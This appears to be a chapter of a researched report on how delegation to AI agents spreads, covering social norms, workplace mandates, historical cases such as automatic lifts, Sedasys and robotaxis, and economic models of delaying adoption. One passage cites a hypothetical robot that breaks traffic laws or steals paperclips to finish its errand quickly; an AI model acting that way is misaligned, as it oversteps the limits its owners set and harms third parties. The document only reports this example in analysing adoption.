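These experiments let everyone in a group meet everyone else, whereas a bookkeeper sees only a few of the people in her trade. How a norm spreads then depends on how many examples she needs to see before she adopts it. Everall and colleagues distinguish simple contagion, in which one exposure is enough, from complex contagion, which takes several exposures from different people. News that an agent can pay bills should spread by simple contagion. If the bookkeeper's willingness to use the agent depends on what people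 think of her, she is more likely to need several examples.

Complex contagion spreads poorly through isolated friendships. If the bookkeeper has one friend at a firm where everybody delegates, she hears all about it but still has only one example. For people in one group to see several examples in another, the groups need many ties between them, which network researchers call a wide bridge. In 2010 Centola tested this with an online health forum, which people could join after seeing that their assigned "health buddies" had joined. Where the buddies formed tight clusters, 54% joined, compared with 38% where the links were random.

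This suggests that delegation would spread first within professions and large firms and only slowly between them, a pattern that a national adoption curve would not show. It also suggests that a famous executive who delegates everything does less to establish the norm than three colleagues who delegate at neighbouring desks. Everall and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to build support within clusters rather than rely on highly connected individuals.

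### Misjudging what others think

In an office of ten bookkeepers, eight might privately think it fine to let an agent pay small bills, while each assumes that the others disapprove. So nobody delegates, and everyone takes this as proof that the others disapprove. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another.

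*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently thought that others were less positive about AI than they were, and this lowered their own intention to adopt it. The study measured intentions to adopt AI in general, so it doesn't show how much people would delegate to agents if they knew others' actual attitudes.

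People can also misjudge what others do. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Americans consistently underestimated how many people use AI chatbots to write messages. On average, they guessed that 31.6% do so at least weekly, and they thought their friends and close colleagues used chatbots much less than the public did. Chatbot users gave higher estimates.

Students at one American liberal arts college seem to judge better. They guessed that 64.5% of their fellow students regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally, according to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025). The two questions differ, so the match may be partly luck. Student groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates of how many others used it. This could mean that believing others use AI encourages students to use it, or that students judge the whole college by their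 friends.

People can believe that almost everyone uses AI and still feel that others disapprove of it. In University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*, a researcher describes students who feel that virtually all their peers use AI, while other students and professors give them the impression that using it is bad. The descriptive norm (what people do) has changed, but the injunctive norm (what people approve of) has not. These students already think AI use is common, so polls showing this would not help them. They would need to hear that other people approve of it.

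The pattern seems similar in workplaces. ITPro reports a survey in which 95% of technology executives called AI skills crucial for job security, yet 73% said their company saw using generative AI for one's own work as lazy. At least some of these executives must value AI and think their colleagues look down on it. This may be a sign of pluralistic ignorance, although it is also reasonable to believe that a skill is essential and that using it looks lazy. Two in three people in the survey had noticed coworkers using AI without admitting it.

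Such mistakes last longer when people hide their use of AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) found that workers regarded the ability to remove traces of AI from their work as a sign of expertise. Their colleagues then learn less from them, which slows social learning, and see fewer examples of use, which slows social influence. People who hide their use also escape the penalty for it, so hiding may raise the number of users now but make open use harder for everyone.

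In the worked example, if people believe that only half as many others delegate as actually do, they behave exactly as if half of the penalty were permanent, and delegation collapses from any starting point. A simple poll can correct the mistake. Andreoni and his colleagues ran twelve more societies at the 43% threshold, which had blocked all change before. Some held a poll once a clear majority preferred B, and the others received precise information about what most members preferred. Ten of the twelve switched. Participants in the earlier societies that failed to switch had known how preferences were drifting, so the polls probably helped by making people confident that others were ready to act.

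Nobody has yet shown that such information changes how people use AI. A University of Technology Sydney trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) set out to test whether students' misperceptions of others affect their adoption of generative AI, but the entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

### Mandates and competition

Employers can try to reverse the norm by requiring AI use, so that the employees who don't use it are the ones who have to explain themselves. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, wrote in a memo to his staff that "reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation." He told teams to show why AI could not do a job before they asked for more people, and he made AI use part of performance reviews.

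A mandate has the same effect in the worked example as a better agent. If it makes refusing to delegate as bad for a bookkeeper as losing 0.3 hours a week, the keenest one starts and the others follow. If her employer then withdrew the mandate, she would carry on, because the penalty for delegating when others don't has gone. Once everybody delegates, every gain in the example would have to fall by more than 0.5 hours before anyone went back. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* finds the same kind of lag in a more realistic version of Granovetter's model. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the conditions that reverse a change differ from those that started it.

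Unlike an improvement in the agents, a mandate also makes it harder to judge or blame workers for delegating. Colleagues who see the bookkeeper choose an agent may conclude that she is lazy, but they can conclude nothing about her if she is following orders. An employer who orders her to let the agent release payments will also find it hard to blame her for doing so if a payment goes astray.

In his newsletter, the software engineer Kent Beck discusses the Shopify memo and doubts that change works this way. He thinks workers are moved more by success stories from people like them than by orders, and he expects malicious compliance from those who fear looking like non-users more than they value the tool. A programmer can satisfy a rule about using AI by having a chatbot reword her emails. If everyone does this, the employer's dashboard shows 100% adoption even though workers delegate no more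 substantial work than before.

Adoption also depends heavily on what managers do themselves. Chief Learning Officer's *The rise of AI shadow culture* observes that when leaders urge staff to use AI but rarely use it in front of them, people become less sure what is acceptable. Most engineers at the company Gai studied ignored a coding assistant that the company promoted but did not require. The published accounts of mandates do not measure whether requiring it would have worked better, or for how long.

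Competition puts pressure on firms rather than workers. If rivals cut their costs by delegating, holding back becomes more expensive every year, whatever people think of delegation. Mansfield assumed this of coal and steel companies in 1961. The pressure depends on the task's share of a firm's costs. The furniture maker would save 35 minutes a week, or €28 at €48 an hour, which is too little for a rival to undercut it. An accounting practice that pays bills for 200 such clients would save about 117 hours a week, roughly the work of three people, and competitors would soon charge less than a practice that refused to delegate.

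The Chicago students describe the same kind of race: they feel they need AI to keep up with the others. A race can spread a practice even while most participants still dislike it. If that happened with agents, delegation would rise without any change in what people approve of, and attitude surveys would not predict the increase.

### Do the adoption figures show a jump?

None of the main data series shows a jump like the one in the worked example. AI use among UK firms and American employees has risen over several years without one, and the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Anthropic's records lengthened smoothly.

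Growth in the Census Bureau's series has sped up, which is the pattern we would look for under Young's theory. The share of American firms using AI grew at an annual rate of about 40% between November 2025 and mid-April 2026, and nearly 60% between then and early October. Contagion with a fixed rate of contact cannot produce this acceleration, because percentage growth should fall from the start. Social influence could, but so could better AI models or noise in the survey. The acceleration disappears if the mid-April estimate was only 0.6 percentage points too low.

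A smooth national adoption curve doesn't rule out sudden jumps in individual offices. If 1,000 offices each went from no delegation to complete delegation within a month, but a few did so in 2026, many in 2028 and the last ones in 2031, the total would still follow an ordinary S-curve. Records for separate teams within firms would be more revealing. If thresholds matter, many teams should delegate almost nothing, many should delegate a great deal, and few should fall in between. Private gains that vary from person to person would put more teams in the middle, though a manager's order could also push a whole team to one extreme.

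The published figures are too coarse for this test. The ONS figure for firms where most staff use AI daily gives only one point on the distribution and covers chatbots as well as agents. The records that Gai's team had on one company's engineers would suit the test better if they identified teams. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the spread of delegation to AI as one of the questions researchers have to model.

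A forecaster could also ask people for their thresholds. A survey might ask bookkeepers whether they would let an agent pay bills under €5,000 if none of their colleagues did, or a quarter, or half. Some would give the wrong answer, since people often fail to notice how much others influence them. But even rough answers would show whether thresholds bunch together, as in the worked example, or spread out enough for delegation to grow gradually.

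## Earlier machines that people were slow to trust

People have handed decisions to machines before, and those cases are another way to judge how fast they will delegate to AI agents. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators, a machine called Sedasys did part of an anaesthetist's job, and robotaxis drive themselves. People hesitated to use all three for different reasons, and the delay did not always make the machine safer.

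### Lifts without operators

According to the historical record, fear played a much smaller part in the slow adoption of driverless lifts than the popular story suggests. For most of the first half of the twentieth century, automatic lifts couldn't cope with a busy office building. In the popular version, engineers invented the driverless lift in 1900 and the public hated it until a strike by New York's lift operators in 1945 and some reassuring new features changed people's minds. Henn (2015) told this version on American public radio, in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, as a lesson for companies building self-driving cars.

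*The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray for the trade magazine Elevator World, traces the early designs. In 1891 the inventor Andrew Coyle applied for a patent on an elevator with a button for each floor. In the mid-1890s Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, designed one that "unskilled persons" could use in private houses. These elevators served one passenger or group at a time, so they suited buildings with few passengers.

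In 1925, engineers at the lift maker Otis designed a lift that needed no operator and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. Otis sold it for apartment houses. According to a 1927 company paper that Gray cites, a building with two lifts running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year. Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves, perhaps because automatic doors weren't safe enough unattended. The same engineers designed a version with an operator for large buildings, and Gray takes the many switches on its control panel as a sign that they were reluctant to remove the operator.

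Traffic was a harder problem in offices. A forty-storey building might have twenty lifts, and an employee called a starter told the operators when to leave. Gray, interviewed in *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior* (Goldstein, 2024), said that operators stayed until the 1950s because nobody could yet automate the starter's job. The first office building with self-service lifts opened in Dallas in 1950, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its new system made push-button lifts practical in busy offices for the first time, at a price 2.5% above that of operator-run cars.

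In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, applied for a patent in which he called operatorless lifts "not practical" for busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his alternative, a television camera in each car that would let an operator at a console in the lobby see the passengers, ask for their floors and send the car off. Firms that have one employee watch several AI agents on a screen use much the same compromise.

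Riders were uneasy too. When Lever House, a glass office tower, opened in New York in the early 1950s, some people stepped into a lift, saw no operator and stepped out again. Gray told Goldstein that they got over this quickly. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* lists passengers' comfort alongside practical need among the reasons buildings kept operators, so unease played some part. But it seems to have faded within weeks or months wherever people had to use the lift every day.

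The strike had little to do with automation. Joshua Freeman's *Working Class New York* recounts that 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers walked out on 24 September 1945, after a long dispute over whether building owners would accept the contract terms that a government panel had recommended. More than 1.5 million people stayed at home or wandered the streets, and an arbitrator eventually gave the strikers favourable terms. Freeman puts the estimated loss to the economy at $100 million. Henn gives the same figure for lost taxes, but according to Freeman, tax collections fell by $8 million a day, or at most $56 million over a week.

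Census Bureau records put the number of elevator operators nationwide at about 87,000 in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The highest count came five years after the strike, which suggests that the strike did not quickly turn building owners against operators. It may still have mattered later, because it showed owners the risk of depending on operators, and the settlement probably made operators more expensive.

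*Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a 1963 news report, quotes a union president as saying that New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. That is a fall of about 9% a year, which is slow for a machine that already worked. Much of the delay was financial, because owners had to replace expensive equipment before they could save on wages. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, which it expected to recover within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That implies each operator cost at least $6,150 a year, about six times the 1927 figure, while prices had less than doubled, so owners had good reason to automate.

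Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* records that a Chicago union with 4,000 members campaigned against automatic lifts in 1953. Its president told tenants that their rent wouldn't fall and that operators prevented assaults and robberies. He was defending his members' jobs, but he had a point about safety. Operators had watched over passengers as well as driving the lift, and automation replaced only the driving. By 1963 some young women in New York refused to enter an empty lift and waited until half a dozen people were inside. Some newer buildings installed cameras so that the doorman could watch.

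Henn credits a red stop button, a recorded voice and advertisements showing children and grandmothers with calming the public about operatorless elevators. The voice and the advertisements were real, but the button wasn't new. Mailloux's panel had a stop button in the 1890s, and Otis's operatorless design of 1925 had a safety switch. Gray told Goldstein that he knew of no change to the buttons when operators left.

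Less visible changes probably did more for safety. By the 1950s machines closed the doors and brought the car level with the floor. The engineer Charles Lerch wrote in a 1953 patent application that automatic lifts were "substantially safer" than manual ones because they did not rely on human judgement for either task. Lerch was selling equipment for such lifts and gave no accident figures, but the argument is plausible. So the delay before 1950 did improve safety, because engineers used the time to improve lifts that people were already using in houses and apartment blocks. The slow replacement of old lifts after 1950 improved safety much less.

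### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, gave patients the fast-acting sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. An overdose can stop a patient breathing, and the drug's American label reserves it for people trained in general anaesthesia. The machine monitored oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness so that a nurse or doctor without that training could supervise it.

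The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the idea promising enough to grant the application faster review in April 2008. In May 2009 a panel of outside experts recommended approval, on condition that the label required a three-person team, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. But by the spring of 2010 the FDA had refused. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the FDA wanted more data, with anaesthetists in the comparison group, and that Johnson & Johnson complained the FDA had never raised this before.

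The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the refusal. The society objected that there was too little safety data, that the machine was limited in how it measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and that it could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review). Johnson & Johnson appealed, and the FDA (2013) approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, but only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy or nearly healthy adults having one of two kinds of examination.

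Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential American market for SEDASYS at 15 million procedures. Ethicon began selling the machine in October 2014, reached only a handful of sites and withdrew it in March 2016. It said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products, and according to AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, it denied that safety played any part. But ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* shows that Ethicon had begun a Class 1 recall of the device in May 2015. The FDA uses that category for defects that could cause serious injury or death.

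The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government study of failed innovations, attributes the machine's failure to a lack of demand, caused by anaesthetists' opposition and the small number of routine procedures for which hospitals could use it. The narrow approval probably also weakened the financial case, because a hospital that must keep an anaesthetist on duty for its sicker patients saves little by letting a machine sedate the healthy ones.

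The anaesthetists who opposed the machine had income at stake, but their warnings still deserve weight because they described the failure a nurse is least prepared to handle, a patient who becomes too deeply sedated. The FDA's panel had no comparable financial interest, and its support for approval with a three-person team suggests that the risk was real but manageable.

It is unclear how much the years of review improved safety. The FDA did limit the machine to the patients least likely to have complications, but the panel had proposed its own safeguard by May 2009, four years before the approval. The delay after the launch had almost no benefit, because hardly anybody was using the machine. Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* enrolled 51 patients before the company ended it. If a problem affects one patient in 50, there is more than a one-in-three chance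 that none of 51 patients will have it. Hospitals stopped using Sedasys without learning whether it was safer or more dangerous than usual sedation.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are closer to AI agents than lifts are, because software makes the decisions and companies keep changing it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In August 2023, California let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

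Most American drivers have said they are afraid to ride in self-driving cars. In the yearly survey by AAA, the American motoring association, the share rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* cites older surveys in which fewer than half of American consumers trusted self-driving cars and a quarter of drivers said they would never ride in one.

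Use of self-driving taxis grew despite public distrust. Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025, and Fortune reported more than half a million in November 2026. In AAA's 2025 survey, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, but that is roughly 30 million people, far more than Waymo's cars could carry. Growth probably depended on how fast Waymo could add cars and get permission to use them. When supply is this short, a survey of the whole population doesn't predict adoption well.

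An accident then showed a danger that Cruise hadn't prepared for. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The robotaxi wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and pulled over to the kerb, which is usually the safe thing to do after a crash. But she was under the car, and it dragged her about six metres.

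California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change the software, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business. The DMV's decision effectively removed Waymo's main competitor from the road, but public opinion hardly changed. AAA's survey after the collision found slightly less fear of self-driving cars than the one before it.

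Waymo kept operating, and its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On those figures, a rider who takes the same trip with a human driver is more than five times as likely to be in an injury crash. The evidence on deaths is much thinner. About 1.25 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had three or four fatal accidents over 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

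The figure is also weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025, after nearly two years of driverless trips with its own staff. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company's cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. It then stopped freeway rides in all five of its 13 operating areas that offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

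The ban was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars still drive and gather experience on city streets, where their record is strongest. But the order also covers the permit for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo can't use driverless trips on the state's freeways to show that it has solved the problem. Whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes depends on how Waymo's freeway record compares with that of human drivers, which the 82% figure doesn't measure.

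### Comparing the delays

When a delay clearly made a machine safer, people were using a simpler form of it in the meantime. Passengers rode in automatic lifts in houses for decades before people trusted them in offices, and Waymo drove on city streets for years before it took the public onto freeways. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* lists lessons from operating lifts among the sources of new safety devices. Hospitals, by contrast, used Sedasys so little that they learned almost nothing from it.

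Other delays mostly wasted time. After automatic lifts worked in offices, owners kept operators for years because new equipment was expensive. People who avoided robotaxis in 2023 out of fear did not make the cars any safer. If Waymo's figures are right, some of these people were hurt in ordinary cars and would not have been hurt in a robotaxi.

The three cases are better evidence about private doubt, money and law than about social norms, because social disapproval of users doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in any of them. Nobody seems to have thought less of a person for riding in a lift alone. Sedasys comes closest, because doctors who used it still had to work with the anaesthetists it might replace, but the accounts of its failure mention professional opposition and sales, not a loss of standing for those doctors. The social penalty for relying on AI has no good parallel in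 these cases, because colleagues judge a bookkeeper partly by whether she does the task herself.

These examples are also a poor sample of the machines people once doubted. Companies selling new technology tend to cite the successes. Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* includes driverless trains and cruise control, but not Sedasys. Suppose people doubted 100 machines, of which 30 succeeded and 70 failed. If writers mention 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, a reader will see 27 successes and three or four failures, and conclude that about 90% of doubted machines succeed when the true figure is 30%.

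The automatic lift is unusual even among successful machines because it eliminated an occupation. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports a study by the economist James Bessen, who found that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. In most other jobs, machines took over some of the tasks and people kept the rest, which may be the more likely future for bookkeepers.

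### Software without lift shafts or licences

Firms can adopt agents without the building work that slowed the spread of automatic lifts. Installing automatic lifts in the Empire State Building cost $2 million and took about two years, whereas a firm that already pays for an agent can let it act alone by changing a setting. If agents have a flaw that people notice only after wide use, as happened when automatic lifts left no one to keep an eye on passengers, firms may all discover it at about the same time.

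Updates also make it harder to build trust. A lift that ran safely in 1953 was the same lift in 1954, so its record still counted, whereas an agent's record counts for less each time the supplier replaces the model. Robotaxis have the same problem, because an update can fix every car at once but can also give them all the same fault, and a fix may not be ready. Carscoops reported at the end of November 2026 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day and had no fix yet for one of them.

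Regulators can restrict how a physical machine is used. The FDA limited Sedasys to healthy adults having routine examinations, and California barred Waymo from only one type of road. No public authority issues permits for agents that pay invoices, so a firm has to write its own limits, such as paying only known suppliers and only bills under €5,000. A firm can do this faster than a regulator could, but the person writing the limits may be the one who wants to save money on bookkeeping.

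Agents' failures are also harder to see. The clip of a Waymo trying to pass the police spread widely online, and Cruise's cameras recorded its collision. If an agent sends €4,800 to the wrong account, the mistake appears in one firm's books, and that firm has good reason to keep quiet. Other firms learn nothing from it, and the agent's supplier learns of it only if the firm complains.

On the other hand, people have less reason to hold back from delegating a payment than from trusting a lift, a car or a sedation machine, because a mistaken payment rarely hurts anyone physically and those machines can kill. This is another reason to expect agents to spread faster than these machines did.

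## Does hesitation make deployment safer or only later?

Hesitation stops people from delegating tasks even when they would gain from it after allowing for their own losses from failures. It can therefore make society better off only by sparing other people, such as customers and suppliers, or by also holding back some people who underestimate the risk. Whether it does so depends on five claims:

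- Agents become safer with time.
- People are most reluctant to delegate where mistakes do the most damage.
- Somebody uses the time gained to reduce the risks.
- Reluctance doesn't lead people to use agents in secret.
- The delay doesn't end in a sudden rush.

### What a year's delay does to the harm

Suppose the harm from an average delegated task falls by 30% a year, continuously, however many people use agents. The total harm from delegation is then

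H = ∫ D(t) × h × e^(−0.3t) dt

where D(t) is the number of tasks people delegate at time t and h is the harm each would do today. If everybody starts a year later, every task goes to an agent that has had an extra year to improve, so H falls to e^(−0.3), or 74%, of what it was. The delay cuts harm by 26%, whatever the shape of the adoption curve.

Waiting also means giving up the time the agent would save. Suppose the furniture maker's agent would currently fail on one Friday in 200, and the firm would lose 100 hours each time. The firm would lose 30 minutes a week on average and save 35, so delegating would be just worthwhile. Over all the years to come, its losses would add up to nearly 87 hours, or just over 64 if it started a year later. Waiting a year would spare the firm about 22 hours of losses, but it would give up 30 hours of savings.

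Delay is easier to justify if failures also hurt others. If suppliers and customers lost as much as the firm did, a year's delay would prevent about 45 hours of losses in total, more than the 30 hours lost by waiting. With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm to others starts at 11 minutes a week or more.

Now suppose agents become safer only because people use them, see them fail and get the faults repaired. The harm from each task then depends on how many tasks agents have already done, and the first million tasks cause the same harm whether they happen in 2027 or 2028. A year's delay doesn't reduce the total harm, and the firm still loses its 30 hours. If half of the 30% improvement came from the passing of time and half from use, the delay would cut harm by 14%.

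A single firm can't easily tell these cases apart. If it waits a year, it gets a safer agent either way, because other firms will have found the faults. But a social norm holds back a whole profession at once, and if every accounting firm waits, nobody finds the faults that appear only in accounting work.

Agents probably improve in both ways. Developers release better models on their own schedule, and Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled in four months of 2025, before most bookkeepers had tried an agent. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the suggestion that an AI that became extremely good at programming would develop general skills and so need little feedback to advance in other areas. If so, waiting is more useful than experience with earlier machines would suggest.

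Other faults appear only in use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Another year of the same tests would probably not have exposed the mistake.

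A more accurate agent is not necessarily more reliable. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A bookkeeper deciding whether to let an agent release money cares mostly about reliability.

Harm per task can rise while agents make fewer mistakes, because more capable agents get more authority. An agent that only drafts payments can't lose any money, while one that negotiates with suppliers and pays them can lose a lot. If mistakes became 26% rarer in a year but each did twice the damage, harm per task would rise by 48%.

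### Waiting before a step that nobody can take back

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone an irreversible step that looks worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher's example was building on unspoilt land. Somebody who waits can still build next year and may learn something first. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open the option value.

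Suppose the accountants in a small country are deciding whether to let agents pay all their clients' bills. There is an 80% chance that the agents are sound and delegating is worth €10 million a year, and a 20% chance that they have a hidden flaw and delegating costs €30 million a year. The average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or €2 million a year, so on that basis the accountants should start. The table shows what they can expect over two years if any flaw would come to light by the end of the first year.

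| How the flaw comes to light | Can they stop delegating? | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time alone | Yes | €10 million | €8 million |
| With time alone | No | €4 million | €8 million |
| Only if they use the agents | Yes | €10 million | €2 million |
| Only if they use the agents | No | €4 million | €2 million |

Waiting is best in only one of the four cases, when time alone reveals the flaw and the accountants can't go back. In that case they start in the second year only if the agents turn out to be sound, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or €8 million. If the flaw shows only in use, they learn nothing by waiting a year.

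Which of these cases applies to agents depends partly on what firms do after they delegate. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's records appeared irreversible, and a firm can usually withdraw an agent's permission to pay bills by changing a setting. But a firm that has dismissed its bookkeepers can't go back to having people do the work so easily, even if every payment the agent made was refundable.

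*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the case in which waiting helps most. Each industry chooses when to switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster but might cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes everyone more confident that none is coming. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster once confidence has grown.

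They illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%. If half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it, full adoption should take about 40 years when the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it raises growth to 3.8%.

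In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. The damage from a disaster grows along with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison.

These figures are a poor guide to how long firms should wait before using agents. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. At the lower growth rate, their formula implies that no industry switches for about 18 years. A bookkeeper who could already save 35 minutes a week would lose that time by waiting. The results also depend on how soon a dangerous technology would cause a disaster. If that took two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about 12 or 13 years.

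Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology, though they accept that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted, so nobody learns anything without adoption.

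If the accountants in the example learn in this way and can stop whenever they like, they should all start at once, and trying the agents is worthwhile even if the chance of a flaw is as high as 40%. If they learned nothing from trying the agents, the limit would be 25%. If they can't stop, the best plan is for two-thirds of them to start in the first year. This plan is worth about €4.7 million, compared with €4 million if everyone starts and €2 million if everyone waits, because two-thirds are enough to reveal most flaws and the rest avoid being stuck with a bad system.

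Gans's result doesn't always favour speed. When adoption is irreversible, someone who thinks AI is probably worthwhile should slow down a little to learn more, and someone who thinks it probably isn't should sometimes allow some use for the same reason. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, Gans has in mind harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. A test with invented invoices could catch many of the ways a payment agent goes wrong, but it is less likely to reveal what fraudsters will try once they know that thousands of firms use the same agent.

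Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, and for harms that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while. For example, a supplier may take weeks to complain about a misdirected payment. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far firms may scale up a technology at each date and changes as evidence arrives. Firms may scale up more slowly without penalty. In their model, this policy gives society the best guarantee against the worst case, even when the regulator doesn't know what firms know or how much they care about harm to others.

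### Where people are most cautious

Suppose agents would do 100 tasks, 90 with an expected harm of one unit each and 10 with an expected harm of 50 units each, for a total of 590 units. If disapproval stops 14 tasks at random, expected harm falls by 14% on average. If it stops the 14 riskiest tasks, expected harm falls by 85%, and if it stops only low-risk tasks, by about 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people already reserve most of their caution for risky tasks. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none seemed to use the kind of model behind today's chatbots. This is partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation that may arise, and partly because of regulation.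 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that slow adoption protects people, because a firm will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has worked reliably in less critical jobs, and a system that followed instructions too literally would fail in those jobs. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

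The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. The project's members, who forecast rapid progress in AI, say that a hospital had to formally decide to adopt the older prediction tools, pay heavily for them and train its staff before anyone could use them, whereas doctors took up chatbots mostly without involving the hospital. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and add that workers in many fields use AI against company policy.

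*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the guide, think such second opinions are sensible, since even an unreliable AI can help a doctor catch errors.

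These surveys measure different things, and neither measures delegation, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision. The dispute is partly about whether typical users or the least careful ones matter more. If 95% of firms are careful with payments and 5% let agents pay anyone, a survey of typical firms will look reassuring even though most of the losses may come from the 5%.

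Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to restrain doctors. These are mostly rules with penalties. Private doubt also increases with the stakes, since the more damage a failure would do, the lower the failure rate a bookkeeper can accept. There is much less reason to think that social disapproval increases with the stakes.

In the experiments on the social penalty, people objected most to using AI for manual tasks and for tasks that express care for somebody. The bookkeeper may therefore lose more standing by having an agent apologise to the timber supplier than by having it pay the invoice, although only the payment puts €4,800 at risk. Senior people may also hesitate less where more money is at risk, since they probably lose the least standing by delegating and they approve the largest sums.

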